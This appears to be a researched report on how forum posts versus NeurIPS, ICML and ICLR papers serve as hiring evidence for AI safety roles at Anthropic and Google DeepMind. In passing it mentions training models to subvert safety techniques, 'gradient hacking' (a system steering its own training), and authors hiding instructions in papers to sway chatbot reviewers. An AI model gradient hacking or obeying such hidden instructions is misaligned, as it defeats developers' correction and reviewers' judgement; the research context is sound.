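# Alignment Forum posts and peer-reviewed papers as evidence in hiring for AI safety jobs

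## The jobs, the forums and the conferences

AI safety research is technical work to prevent AI systems, including future ones more capable than people, from causing serious harm. Much of it happens at the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") systems, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who want research jobs on these companies' safety teams disagree about what to publish before applying. Some think a good write-up on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked websites for public discussion, is enough, while others think papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences, count for more. The two sides are partly answering different questions, but explaining why requires some background on the jobs and on how each kind of writing is published.

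### The jobs

A lab safety team works inside a frontier AI company to make the company's systems safe. Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety and Alignment Team, led by Rohin Shah, which it described in a 2026 hiring notice on the Alignment Forum. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.) The team aims to reduce existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. Its members work on alignment, which is getting a system to pursue what its developers intend, and on control, which is preventing damage from a system whose alignment has failed. They expect to spend a growing share of their time putting this research into practice.

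Anthropic's Alignment Science team has similar concerns. The job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists projects that give a fair idea of the team's daily work. Staff train a language model to subvert the company's own safety techniques and measure how well it succeeds. They run experiments in which AI systems debate one another, and they write scripts that produce test questions in bulk. They also contribute to research papers, blog posts and talks, so they write for both kinds of outlet.

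The two usual job titles are research scientist and research engineer. Scientists mostly choose and design research, while engineers mostly build and run it. The roles have become less distinct. In February 2025 Google DeepMind advertised them separately and didn't expect engineers to have a PhD. By 2026 the team thought of everyone as a "member of technical staff" who leaned towards one role or the other, though Google kept the older title for a London vacancy in July, Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026). Anthropic puts both titles in one posting. The difference still matters to someone deciding what to publish, because a post or paper mostly shows how well they do the scientist's work of choosing a question, designing an experiment and reasoning from the results. It is harder for a reader to see the quality of the code.

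### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is a public web forum where users write posts, comment on them and vote on both. The votes add up to a score called karma. In this report, a forum post is a research write-up that its author publishes on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, without formal review. Readers discuss it in public comments.

The team behind LessWrong launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 to give alignment researchers a single online hub for discussing every idea in the field. The two sites share a database. Anything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post reaches the Alignment Forum only if somebody promotes it. Each site keeps its own karma, according to the Alignment Forum team, so a post can earn a lot of karma from general LessWrong readers and little from the specialists.

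Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but few people can post there directly. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 FAQ, gives the fullest account of the rules. The site then had roughly 50 to 100 members. Members can post and comment without review and can promote other people's work from LessWrong, so their role is closer to a curator's than an author's. Doing alignment research for a living does not guarantee membership. The administrators offer it when several existing members are excited about a person's work, and they advise people who want to join to write a lot of good alignment material on LessWrong and take part in the discussions there.

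A newcomer can get a post onto the Alignment Forum in two ways. They can publish it on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes it, or they can submit it to the Alignment Forum directly. Direct submissions enter a queue for a decision within three days, according to the forum's notice to non-members. A rejected submission gets at least a one-sentence explanation. Either way, the post is already live on LessWrong, where readers can comment and point out errors. If a post appears on the Alignment Forum, at least one person with standing in the field, or an administrator, thought it worth specialists' time. Posts are therefore screened, but much less strictly than in peer review.

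The membership process used to be more opaque. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a PhD student working on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) recalled applying twice in 2020 and hearing nothing back. A moderator eventually suggested posting to LessWrong and waiting for promotion, but the student used a co-author's account instead. In August 2021, the administrators made it easier for non-members to submit.

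Much alignment research came out on a website because, according to the AI Alignment Forum's founders, the field was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers had not yet agreed on how hard the problem was or which methods to use. The forum's administrators argued that a forum with immediate publication, ratings from many readers and easy linking would serve such a field better than journals or conferences, and would bring newcomers up to speed sooner. Researchers on the forums said more bluntly that conferences were slow, that few of their referees knew anything about alignment, and that many alignment researchers had never learned to write the kind of paper that machine learning referees accept.

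Some of that is now out of date. The forum post *You should go to ML conferences* counted about a third of one year's best-paper awards at ICML as relevant to safety. Its writer guessed that the conferences had two or three times as much safety work on current kinds of AI system as a person would find by following LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and similar channels. That is one reader's impression, and it leaves out conceptual work, in which the same writer put mainstream machine learning one to five years behind the forums. Conference papers also almost never cite forum posts on the same topic, so someone who publishes only on the forums may be well known to safety researchers but unknown to everyone else in machine learning.

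### NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

Here, "conference paper" means a paper that the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR has accepted after peer review. In computer science, these conferences serve much of the purpose that journals serve in other fields.

The procedure is much the same at all three. Under the NeurIPS (2026) rules, authors upload a paper of up to nine pages, plus references and appendices, after removing their names from the text and any code. The organisers can reject a paper that breaks the rules before any referee sees it, which is called a desk rejection. Several referees, who are also researchers, then read the paper without knowing who wrote it, and the authors never learn who the referees were. The authors then reply to the reviews. At NeurIPS they can write up to 10,000 characters per review and report new results, but they cannot revise the paper. ICLR lets authors revise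 during review. The referees discuss the paper with each other and with an area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers. Area chairs and the senior area chairs above them make the decision.

Referees judge two things, which ICLR's organisers describe as correctness (does convincing evidence back the main claims?) and significance (is the finding new, unexpected and important?). The organisers consider correctness mostly objective, if laborious to check, and significance "entirely subjective". What an acceptance can show about an author also depends on how consistently referees apply each standard.

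All this takes three to five months, going by the calendars that ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR published for their latest rounds. Roughly a quarter of submissions are accepted, according to figures from ICML (2026), NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) and ICLR (2026).

| Conference | Paper due | Decision | Wait | Accepted, latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
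| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 13 weeks | 6,552 of 24,661 (26.6%) |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 20 weeks | 5,290 of 21,575 (24.5%), for 2025 |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 12 weeks | 5,355 of 19,525 (27.4%), for ICLR 2026 |

The ICLR percentage is a share of all 19,525 submitted papers, including any withdrawn after poor reviews. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers in total, and the organisers desk-rejected another 779. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that stayed to the end.

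A rejection can double the wait for a final decision. A paper rejected by ICML on 30 April 2026 could go to NeurIPS a week later, but that decision would not come until 24 September, almost eight months after the ICML deadline. This is a long time for someone to apply for jobs without a result to show.

Newcomers face worse odds than average. According to ICLR, about a fifth of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author who was one of the conference's referees or organisers. A quarter of these were desk-rejected, and those that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The organisers add that many of these submissions were still excellent. For ICLR 2027, they have limited each author to one paper that has no author qualified to referee.

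The conferences also differ in what they make public. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets authors choose whether to release the reviews of rejected ones. ICLR keeps every submission online with its authors' names, including rejected and withdrawn papers, so an employer can find a candidate's unsuccessful submissions as easily as the accepted ones.

### Preprints and workshop papers

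A preprint is one of two formats that fall between the forum post and the conference paper. Authors post it on arXiv, a public archive, where moderators screen it but no referee reviews it. It looks like a conference paper, but the checking it has had is closer to that of a forum post. All three conferences allow authors to post a preprint during review. NeurIPS instructs its referees not to search for preprints, and ICML forbids authors to advertise the work as an ICML submission before the decision. Posting a preprint gives the work a public date and lets people read it months before the conference decides.

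Workshops are small events that run alongside a conference, usually on a narrower topic, and they review papers to a lower standard than the conference does. ICML hosted 44 of them in 2026. Workshop papers can be short, and one NeurIPS workshop this year set a limit of four pages. Review is also quick. NeurIPS suggested 29 August as the submission date and required organisers to send decisions by 29 September. NeurIPS and ICML both allow submissions that have already appeared at a workshop, as long as the workshop published no formal proceedings, so authors can get a first round of outside criticism and later send a fuller version to the main track.

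### Publications as hiring signals

A hiring signal is something an employer can observe about an applicant that changes their estimate of how well the applicant would do the job. Employers need signals because research projects take months, so research ability is hard to see directly in an interview of an hour or so.

Employers want evidence that is hard to fake because a signal is less useful when more weak applicants have it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would do the job well, and 40 of those 100 have a certain kind of publication, as do 36 of the other 900. An employer who sees the publication can put the applicant's chance of being good at 40 in 76, a little over half, up from one in ten. If something that looks the same becomes easy to produce, and 180 of the 900 have it, the chance drops to 40 in 220, or 18%, even though the strong applicants are as strong as before.

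AI has made this more pressing. ICLR's organisers complain of "paper-shaped objects" that people can now generate without understanding the claims in them or being able to verify them. At ICLR 2026 they desk-rejected every paper in which they confirmed references to works that do not exist. A tidy abstract and competent-looking results are therefore weaker evidence than they were a few years ago, and the same must be true of a tidy forum post, which has no referee to get past. It is still hard to fake a claim that has survived a sceptical referee, or an argument that its author has defended against knowledgeable strangers in the comments.

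The same organisers say that one purpose of peer review is to help with decisions about jobs. They reason that the true impact of research often takes years to show, and that acceptance offers an "intermediate quality signal" in the meantime. This is the organisers' own view of their conference's usefulness, and only safety teams' hiring practice can show whether they use acceptance this way.

### "Enough" and "counts for more"

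One well-documented case of a lab hiring someone on the strength of forum posts alone would show that posts can be enough, at least for that team at that time. It would not show how often this happens.

A conference paper counts for more than a forum post if an employer would rather interview an applicant with an accepted paper than an otherwise identical applicant with a post of similar quality. Success stories are poor evidence on this, because people who publish at conferences also tend to differ from other applicants in their training, their supervisors and the time they have put in.

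Whether posts alone can get someone hired is a separate question from whether papers count for more than posts. A team might hire someone on posts alone and still favor the applicant with a paper when choosing between two people. Or it might rate posts and papers equally but consider neither sufficient until somebody it trusts has vouched for the applicant. Much of the argument consists of one side giving examples of people hired on posts alone and the other replying that papers count for more.

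Posts and papers are also hard to compare because they are often the same work. A researcher who finishes a project in April can put a write-up on LessWrong that week and a preprint on arXiv soon after, submit the paper to NeurIPS in May, and present a short version at a workshop in December whether or not the main track accepts the paper. *You should go to ML conferences* recommends turning some LessWrong posts into conference papers, particularly those that explain the limits of safety methods people are likely to try. The researcher then has to decide whether a referee's acceptance adds enough to work that employers can already read to justify weeks of rewriting and months of waiting.

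## What each kind of publication shows about its author

In a 2025 guide for newcomers, Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, lists the four formats in rising order of formality. A blog post, on LessWrong or a personal site, is the simplest. A preprint is "much more legible" than a post because outsiders can more easily recognise it as research and judge it, and it takes little extra work if the post was good. Workshop papers come next, then conference papers, which face a fairly high bar, though Nanda warns that acceptance decisions are very noisy. He adds that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, care less about peer review than those in most academic fields.

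The ranking covers effort and recognisability, but how much an employer learns from each format also depends on whether anyone on the team reads the work.

### Forum posts

A forum post can contain almost anything, from a hunch to a full set of experiments, which makes it useful to an employer who wants to see how someone thinks. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda regrets that the standard paper format pushes authors to leave out much of what they learned, such as which steps kept failing, what they misunderstood for months, and what they suspect but can't yet defend. He likes to put this material in an appendix or an accompanying blog post. It is relevant to hiring because research teams base many of their decisions on such half-proven judgements.

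Commenters check some posts much more carefully than others. A long technical discussion under a post shows how its author responds to criticism, which a conference paper rarely does. A post with no comments may be sound, or nobody may have read it carefully. Someone who doesn't know the author and doesn't have time to read the post can infer little beyond the author's interest in the subject and energy to write about it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, remarks in his collected Alignment Forum comments that people often know their own blog posts aren't very good.

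### Preprints and workshop papers

A preprint usually needs methods, results and references to earlier work. A first-time author also needs an endorsement from someone who has already posted several papers in the same category. Google Scholar then lists the preprint and counts its citations. A stranger can infer from a preprint that the author finished a project and knows roughly how the field presents its results, but can't safely infer that the results are right.

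Nanda and David Manheim, an AI safety researcher who publishes both on the forums and in journals, give very different impressions of how much extra work it takes to turn a post into a paper. Issa Rice spent perhaps 20 hours writing one forum post and then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. Manheim, the co-author, added between 20 and 60 more and put the total closer to 150, according to *All of Davidmanheim's Comments + Replies*. Much of that time went on further writing, figures and citations, which Manheim considered real improvements, unlike the time spent on adopting a more scholarly style and adjusting page margins. Both accounts could be right if Nanda is thinking of an experimental write-up that is already close to a paper, since Rice's post was conceptual and needed heavy rewriting. For conceptual work, a preprint is evidence of several weeks of additional effort, some of it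 spent finding out what others had already done.

A workshop paper shows that a few referees thought the work relevant and basically competent. These referees are more likely than those at the main conference to specialize in the applicant's exact subject. But workshops vary, and an employer who doesn't know the workshop can't tell how much weight to give its acceptance. Nanda thinks newcomers generally overestimate how good work must be for a preprint or a workshop, and encourages them to write up anything interesting they have learned.

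### Conference papers

Acceptance shows a stranger that the work satisfied reviewers who didn't know whose it was. It also suggests that the author can finish a project to a standard that outsiders recognise. Nanda believes that in safety, doing good work that people respect matters more than getting into conferences. He still thinks it plausible that first-author papers at top conferences, especially the first one or two, would meaningfully boost the careers of many of his readers.

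This inference is weaker because a paper has several authors. The order of names roughly indicates who did most of the work, but not who had the idea or who noticed the bug. A famous co-author also doesn't guarantee that the result is correct. Nanda says he is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false.

Acceptance also depends partly on how well the authors know the conventions. Nanda advises the people he supervises to spend most of a project doing the best science they can, and to tailor the paper to a conference only near the end. If those changes make the paper worse, they can reverse them before posting the preprint. The preprint is then better evidence of the authors' judgement than the version the referees approved.

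Luck also affects which papers are accepted. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers gave 10% of submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. The organisers estimated that about half the accepted papers would change if they ran the process again, much as in a similar experiment in 2014. According to Nanda, even among the papers that one committee chose for a "spotlight", the other would have rejected about half.

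These figures imply that each committee accepted around 23% of the papers. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%, so the real committees agreed more often than chance would predict. A paper that one committee accepted had about a 50% chance with the other, compared with roughly 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. Acceptance is therefore some evidence in a paper's favor, but a single rejection is weak evidence against it. The experiment did not test whether people whose papers were accepted were better researchers.

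Colin Raffel, a machine learning academic, offers an explanation that fits these results. Some papers are so bad that any competent committee would reject them, and a few are so good that any would accept them. The rest fall in a "messy middle" where the decision is close to a coin flip. Raffel (2026) points out in *Throwback Thursday* that it makes sense for someone who needs acceptances to write many middling papers and resubmit each one until it gets in. If decisions are independent, a paper with a one-in-four chance at each attempt has a 58% chance of getting in within three attempts, and its earlier rejections won't appear on the CV.

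Raffel wrote this in May 2021, after a round of rejections, and published it almost five years later because he still mostly agreed with it. When he wrote it, he was in his first year on a graduate admissions committee and felt tempted to favour applicants who already had papers at top venues. He tries to resist that temptation, and has hired students with no first-author publications. He thinks the only meaningful way to judge researchers is to read their papers. That is good advice for someone choosing among ten people, but it is harder to follow when there are a thousand.

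### How much an employer should update

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the same publication can matter a great deal to one employer and hardly at all to another. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 of them would do it well. An employer who knows nothing else should give each applicant a 5% chance of being one of them.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants are strong, meaning they would do well in the job, and that 40% of them have a conference paper, compared with 10% of the other applicants. Then 20 strong applicants and 95 weaker ones have a paper. An applicant with a paper has about a 17% chance of being strong, compared with 5% for applicants overall, but about five in six applicants with a paper would still be poor hires.

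Forum posts are easier to produce, so suppose that 50% of strong applicants and 40% of the rest have written one. If the hiring manager hasn't read an applicant's post, it raises the estimated chance that the applicant is strong only from 5% to 6%. But suppose the manager reads every post closely and finds 34 excellent, 15 by strong applicants and 19 by others. An applicant with one of those 34 posts has a 44% chance of being strong.

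| What the hiring manager knows (invented numbers) | Strong applicants, of 50 | Other applicants, of 950 | Chance of being strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| There is a forum post, unread | 25 | 380 | 6% |
| There is a conference paper, known by title | 20 | 95 | 17% |
| There is a forum post, read closely and judged excellent | 15 | 19 | 44% |

A post that the hiring manager has read can easily outweigh a paper the manager knows only by its title. When the applicant is a stranger and nobody opens their work, the paper counts for more, because the employer can easily look up a conference's decision. This situation is likely to be common, since reading all 405 posts at an hour each would take ten working weeks.

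Close reading helps applicants with good posts, but it can hurt those with weak ones. In the example, 371 people have a post that failed to impress the manager, and only 10 of them, under 3%, are strong. That is a lower chance than they would have had if the manager had known nothing about them.

If a hiring manager reads the conference paper, its format matters much less, because acceptance is mainly other people's opinion of work the manager has now judged directly. Acceptance can still be useful evidence if the referees knew something the manager doesn't. An employer shouldn't count a post, a preprint and a conference paper about one project as three separate successes.

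### The academics' case for papers

Most academics who want safety researchers to publish formally are concerned with the field's progress rather than job applications, but much of their argument also applies to hiring. Krueger made the argument in a 2023 LessWrong post, reconstructed from conversations with people working on AI safety outside universities. They gave him three reasons for not submitting to machine learning venues: they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also reports these reasons.

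Krueger answered the first reason by saying that some people they didn't yet know might have valuable expertise. Machine learning researchers were becoming interested in safety, and papers would reach them. He suggested that researchers learn to write papers or hire someone to help, and that funders make funding conditional on "legible outputs".

He also objected to calling academic standards hoops to jump through, because the standards are useful to the researchers who follow them. He thought academics had good reasons to ignore work that lacks the expected rigour and presentation. He complained that much safety work never became public, and that what did was often a Google Doc of about 100 pages. A hiring manager with a stack of applications may well ignore such work too.

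Krueger argued that not publishing creates a "moat", a point he called cynical. Anyone who wants to work on the subject has to talk to the people who started it, and those people needn't worry that someone more skilled will outcompete them. If he is right, a reputation earned entirely inside a small circle is weaker evidence of ability, because fewer people have challenged it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another forum member, thought the charge implausible. He replied that publishing might really not be worth the trouble, or that people might exaggerate the trouble because academic formatting and review are boring and frustrating. Other commenters pointed out that anyone can read a public forum post, and that people who don't publish formally risk losing credit for their ideas. Krueger answered that he wasn't necessarily attributing a motive to anyone. He said that people behaved in a way that shielded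 them from competition, whatever their reasons, and that more competition would push them to write more clearly. Kokotajlo agreed that, at the margin, more people on LessWrong should make their work publishable.

The complaint about prior work is easier to check. Manheim says people can easily believe they are making progress when referees would quickly dismiss their work as a duplicate of something they had never heard of. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how to get computers to handle language, told Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. A paper's related-work section offers some protection against this, and a hiring manager can look at it in a few minutes.

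The academic and alignment communities overlap. *Mechanistic?*, a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra of Harvard's Kempner Institute and Sarah Wiegreffe, describes how funding and demand for supervisors had drawn some language-processing academics towards mechanistic interpretability. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in academia. She compares academics' earlier suspicion of the alignment community to how people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion. An employer with that academic background may at first be more sceptical of a LessWrong post than one who has read the site for years.

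### Opportunity cost, and who can afford to skip papers

The fullest reply to Krueger came from an alignment researcher who works largely on neuroscience and had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work. This commenter argued that, for some people and projects, getting results into a conference would cut their research and communication by half or more, and that trying to get papers accepted could also change which problems they chose. The commenter also argued that a blog post without safety jargon was about as likely as a conference paper to reach machine learning researchers and took far less time, and that anyone who needed something citable could post a preprint.

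The commenter also disagreed that journals were the best way to reach experts. They wrote posts specifically for neuroscientists and started conversations by emailing the people whose work they discussed to ask for comments. They believed this made far more neuroscientists aware of their ideas than the same effort spent on journal papers would have. Authors sometimes told the commenter that nobody outside their own circle, apart from referees, had read their paper so closely before.

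Manheim replied that this commenter was unusually proactive and had a PhD, and that early-career researchers would find it "hard to be taken seriously without some more legible record". This seems right to me when the reader is a stranger, and it explains much of the disagreement. Someone with a doctorate has already passed one recognised test, so they lose less by skipping another than someone who may have nothing else that a busy reader can recognise at a glance. Private correspondence with experts also does little for a job application unless one of them is willing to tell the employer about it.

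Peer review is slow, however, which can make acceptance less useful as evidence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that at the frontier, the wait for even the fastest conferences is like three years elsewhere. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, observed that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts. Acceptance may therefore come too late to change many opinions of widely noticed work. It adds more to a paper that nobody noticed, and most newcomers' papers go unnoticed.

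### Publications that AI can write

Coding agents, AI systems that can write and run programs on their own, have made convincing papers much easier to produce. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel (2026) reports giving an agent a few existing papers, a generic outline of the research process, and a machine with graphics processors. Within a few hours, it had produced a plausible submission. Raffel thinks agents can now produce workshop-quality papers with minimal human help, and says people have used more elaborate systems, with simulated researchers and mock reviews, to get papers into reputable conferences.

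Workshop papers probably lose the most value as evidence. They helped an unknown applicant mainly by showing that the person could take a small project from question to write-up, which an AI agent can now do in an afternoon. Preprints have the same problem. Conference acceptance is still harder to get, but Raffel's report means it no longer guarantees that a person did the research.

Referees are also under strain. NeurIPS received about 9,100 submissions in 2021, when it ran its consistency experiment, and more than twice as many in 2025. Raffel was already describing in 2021 how overloaded referees skim papers and rely on crude rules, such as whether a method beats the previous best score. Some referees now hand the job to ChatGPT. Transformer reports that ICML added a statement condemning this to its ethics rules, and also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to win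 favourable reviews from chatbots. A referee who has not read the paper adds nothing to what an employer could learn by asking a chatbot about it. Committees may now agree with each other more or less than they did in 2021, so the 23% figure applies only to that year.

Forum posts are no more reliable than papers as evidence, because an agent can draft replies to comments as well as the post itself. Even a polite and well-informed discussion is weaker evidence than it used to be. Nanda made a similar point in 2025 about emails to potential mentors. Saying something intelligent about a researcher's work once showed real interest, but language models have made it easy. He thought that linking to research that built on the person's work still took a fair amount of effort, but he wrote that before Raffel's experiment.

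Publication dates now matter more when an employer assesses a candidate. A solid paper or post from 2022 is better evidence of what its author could do unaided than an equally good one from late 2026. The newer work may still show skill in directing AI agents, which is useful in a research job, but the employer would have to ask how the author chose the question and which of the agents' results they rejected.

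## How Anthropic and Google DeepMind screen applicants

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both publish outlines of how they hire. At both labs, written work can first affect an application when someone screens the CVs, before any interview. Neither lab says how long screeners spend on each application or whether they open the links in it.

### Anthropic's advice to all applicants

Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, offers the clearest official support for blog posts. As of 30 November 2026, it advised applicants to put interesting independent research, thoughtful blog posts or contributions to open-source software at the top of their resumes. About half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs, about half had no previous machine learning experience, and some never went to college.

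This advice is for applicants to the whole company, not specifically its safety teams. Anthropic doesn't name LessWrong or the Alignment Forum in it, or the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. "Independent research" could mean a conference paper as easily as a forum post. So the advice is evidence that a good post can help, but it doesn't show whether a paper would help more.

Anthropic gave much the same advice in July 2025, under the heading "We value direct evidence of ability". The wording on its careers page at the time, *Join the team making AI safe*, was slightly more demanding, specifying an "insightful" post or "substantial" contributions to open-source software. Anthropic has kept the advice even though coding agents have since made such posts and contributions much easier to produce. It gives no feedback on resumes, so rejected applicants can't find out whether anyone read their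 posts.

The figure for PhDs shows that Anthropic hires people without one, but whether applicants with PhDs are more likely to be hired depends on how many of them apply. Suppose 1,000 people apply and Anthropic hires 20, of whom 10 have PhDs. If 500 of the applicants had PhDs, both groups had a 2% chance. If only 200 had them, applicants with PhDs had a 5% chance and the others 1.25%. Anthropic doesn't publish how many of its applicants have PhDs, and its figure covers all technical staff, so the share on the safety teams could be quite different.

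### What Anthropic's safety teams ask for

The Alignment Science team has more specific requirements. It wants significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience contributing to empirical AI research, and some familiarity with technical safety research. The advert lists experience writing research papers among the things strong candidates "may also" have, alongside experience with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. Applicants don't need formal educational credentials, although the standard text at the end of the advert asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. The London version of the advert and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), posted in June, had the same criteria.

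A forum post that reports experiments on a safety problem could help an applicant meet two of the three main criteria, empirical research experience and familiarity with the field. A purely conceptual post shows only familiarity with the field, and a conference paper on an unrelated part of machine learning shows only research experience. None of these is very good evidence of engineering skill unless the applicant also publishes the code.

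Anthropic's other safety teams set somewhat different requirements. For *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, the company wants a strong record of scientific research in any field and some work on interpretability. It also wants people who like writing up their results, "even when they're null", meaning that the experiment didn't show the effect the researchers were looking for. A forum post or preprint is a natural place for such results, because conference referees look for findings that are new and important. The team that trains models to behave better has the most conventionally academic requirements. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* lists a master's degree, a PhD or equivalent experience as a qualification, and published work in machine learning or alignment as a plus.

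Anthropic does not require a conference paper or name a conference in any of these adverts. A preprint would count as a research paper in the ordinary sense of the term, but it is less clear whether a long forum post would count as "published work in alignment".

The Anthropic Fellows Program, in which people spend four months on a safety research project with a mentor from the company, has the lowest formal requirements. Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, earlier machine learning experience or published papers, and that it cares much more about whether they can carry out research. According to its advert for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, selection starts with the application and a reference check, followed by technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. An applicant without publications therefore still needs a reference at the first stage.

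More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from it, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time. The company said in its advert for the May and July cohorts that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer, and in April Anthropic (2026) gave a range of 25% to 50%. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because cohorts differ and some fellows presumably turn offers down. They don't show how much a fellowship improves a person's chances of being hired, because Anthropic had already chosen the fellows as promising.

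Most fellows publish after Anthropic has selected them, so someone with relevant skills and a good referee may do better to apply now than to spend a year getting a paper accepted first.

### Anthropic's interviews

Applicants for technical jobs who pass the resume screen take live programming tests, in which they may look things up. Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews and have just as much say in the company's direction. Engineers are authors on all its papers, often first authors. Interviewers also ask about experience and motivation, so applicants can discuss a project they have published.

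Anthropic's hiring process can include up to five interview rounds, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg Businessweek. One round is a "culture interview" about the applicant's values, worldview and approach to ethical dilemmas, in which Anthropic expects applicants to think critically about the company. Failing it more or less ends the application, so a strong publication record is unlikely to help at that point.

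Anthropic also restricts applicants' use of AI. *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) allows applicants to use Claude, the company's AI model, to improve a resume they have drafted themselves. They can't use AI in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic permits it. The company can therefore use these tests to check whether somebody with an impressive paper can work without the AI tools that may have helped produce it.

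Anthropic uses Claude to find people it might approach about jobs, but says Claude doesn't make hiring decisions. Public research could in principle lead to an invitation, although the company doesn't say what Claude searches. Rejected applicants can try again after 12 months, or sooner if their experience or skills have changed materially. A substantial new project might count as such a change, but Anthropic gives no examples.

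### Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team

According to Google DeepMind's 2026 hiring post, applicants to this team send a CV, and the team strongly encourages them to add a note with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they want the job. The team asks for simple, blunt language because the reader will be "made sad by jargon and empty phrases". Staff then screen the CVs and notes together.

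Applicants then have a short interview, which the team designed so that long practice wouldn't help much. It has no "leetcode", the stock programming puzzles that many technology companies set. A fairly small number go on to about four more remote interviews on a range of topics. A very small number then have interviews to match them with a team. The whole process usually takes at least a couple of months.

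Google DeepMind says it wants applicants with three traits, and it doesn't list papers or forum posts among the things it wants. The first trait is mission alignment, which means accepting that AGI might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that the team has a responsibility to do something about it. The second is agency, which means starting things without waiting for instructions and making good choices when much is uncertain. The third is teamwork, which means respecting colleagues and putting the team's needs first.

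The team finds mission alignment especially hard to judge from a CV. It wants applicants whose past jobs had no obvious connection with extreme risks from AI to explain why they are changing direction. A forum post about those risks could make the explanation more convincing, since it would show that the applicant was working on the problem before the vacancy appeared. A conference paper on the same subject would do this just as well, but one on faster image recognition would not, so the subject of a publication probably matters more for this part of the screen than where it appeared. The team also advertised on the Alignment Forum, so it evidently expects some suitable people to read the site, though that doesn't mean it gives extra credit for posting there.

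Some jobs on the Google DeepMind team depend more on engineering than on research experience, but all its researchers need to be fairly skilled engineers. The team cares most about how productive they are with strong coding agents. All its engineering interviews allow unlimited use of agents, and it expects most people who choose not to use them to fail. Anthropic doesn't allow agents in interviews by default. Someone who relied heavily on agents for a published project has already practised what Google DeepMind's interviewers test, but may have to program without them in Anthropic's interviews.

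When the same team was hiring in February 2025, Google DeepMind said that people often overestimated its requirements. Applicants needed to understand the basic reasons for working on alignment and be able to reason about AI systems that didn't exist yet. They didn't need to have read hundreds of alignment posts and papers or to have a plan for solving the whole problem. Research scientists didn't need a PhD if they could show comparable research skill.

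The team said it might ask, for example, whether an AI assistant would "gradient hack" if it learned about its own training process. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical behaviour in which a system acts during training in a way that controls how the training changes it. The question is too vague to have a correct answer, and applicants could ask what the term meant. The interviewers wanted to see how applicants approached a confusing problem. Arguing about such questions in forum comments is reasonable practice, but applicants don't need a record of posts to prove this skill, because the team tests it itself.

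### The difference between teams within Google

Another large safety group at Google DeepMind, Gemini Safety, is responsible for how safely and fairly the company's Gemini models behave. Its adverts give more weight to formal publications. In *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*, an advert still on a job board in June 2026, the company asks for a PhD or equivalent practical experience and for significant experience of post-training (the later stages of training that shape how a model responds). It counts a publication record at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML as an advantage.

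Google DeepMind goes further for one senior job. *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) lists at least one paper at a machine learning conference or in a journal as a minimum qualification. A forum post or an unreviewed preprint wouldn't meet that requirement as written. But the job also requires six years' experience in machine learning and language modelling, and five years of leading teams drawn from several departments is preferred. Most researchers with that background will have published something, so the requirement is weak evidence of what a newcomer needs.

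A fairer comparison leaves the senior job aside and looks at ordinary research scientist jobs.

| Google DeepMind job | Date | Education | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Scientist, Gemini Safety or AGI Safety and Alignment | Early 2025 | PhD an advantage | An advantage |
| Research Scientist, Gemini Safety | Listed June 2026 | PhD or equivalent experience | An advantage |
| Research Scientist, Frontier Safety | June 2026 | Bachelor's degree or equivalent experience | Not mentioned |
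| Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment | July 2026 | Bachelor's degree or equivalent experience | Not mentioned |
| Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety | June 2026 | PhD or equivalent experience | At least one required |

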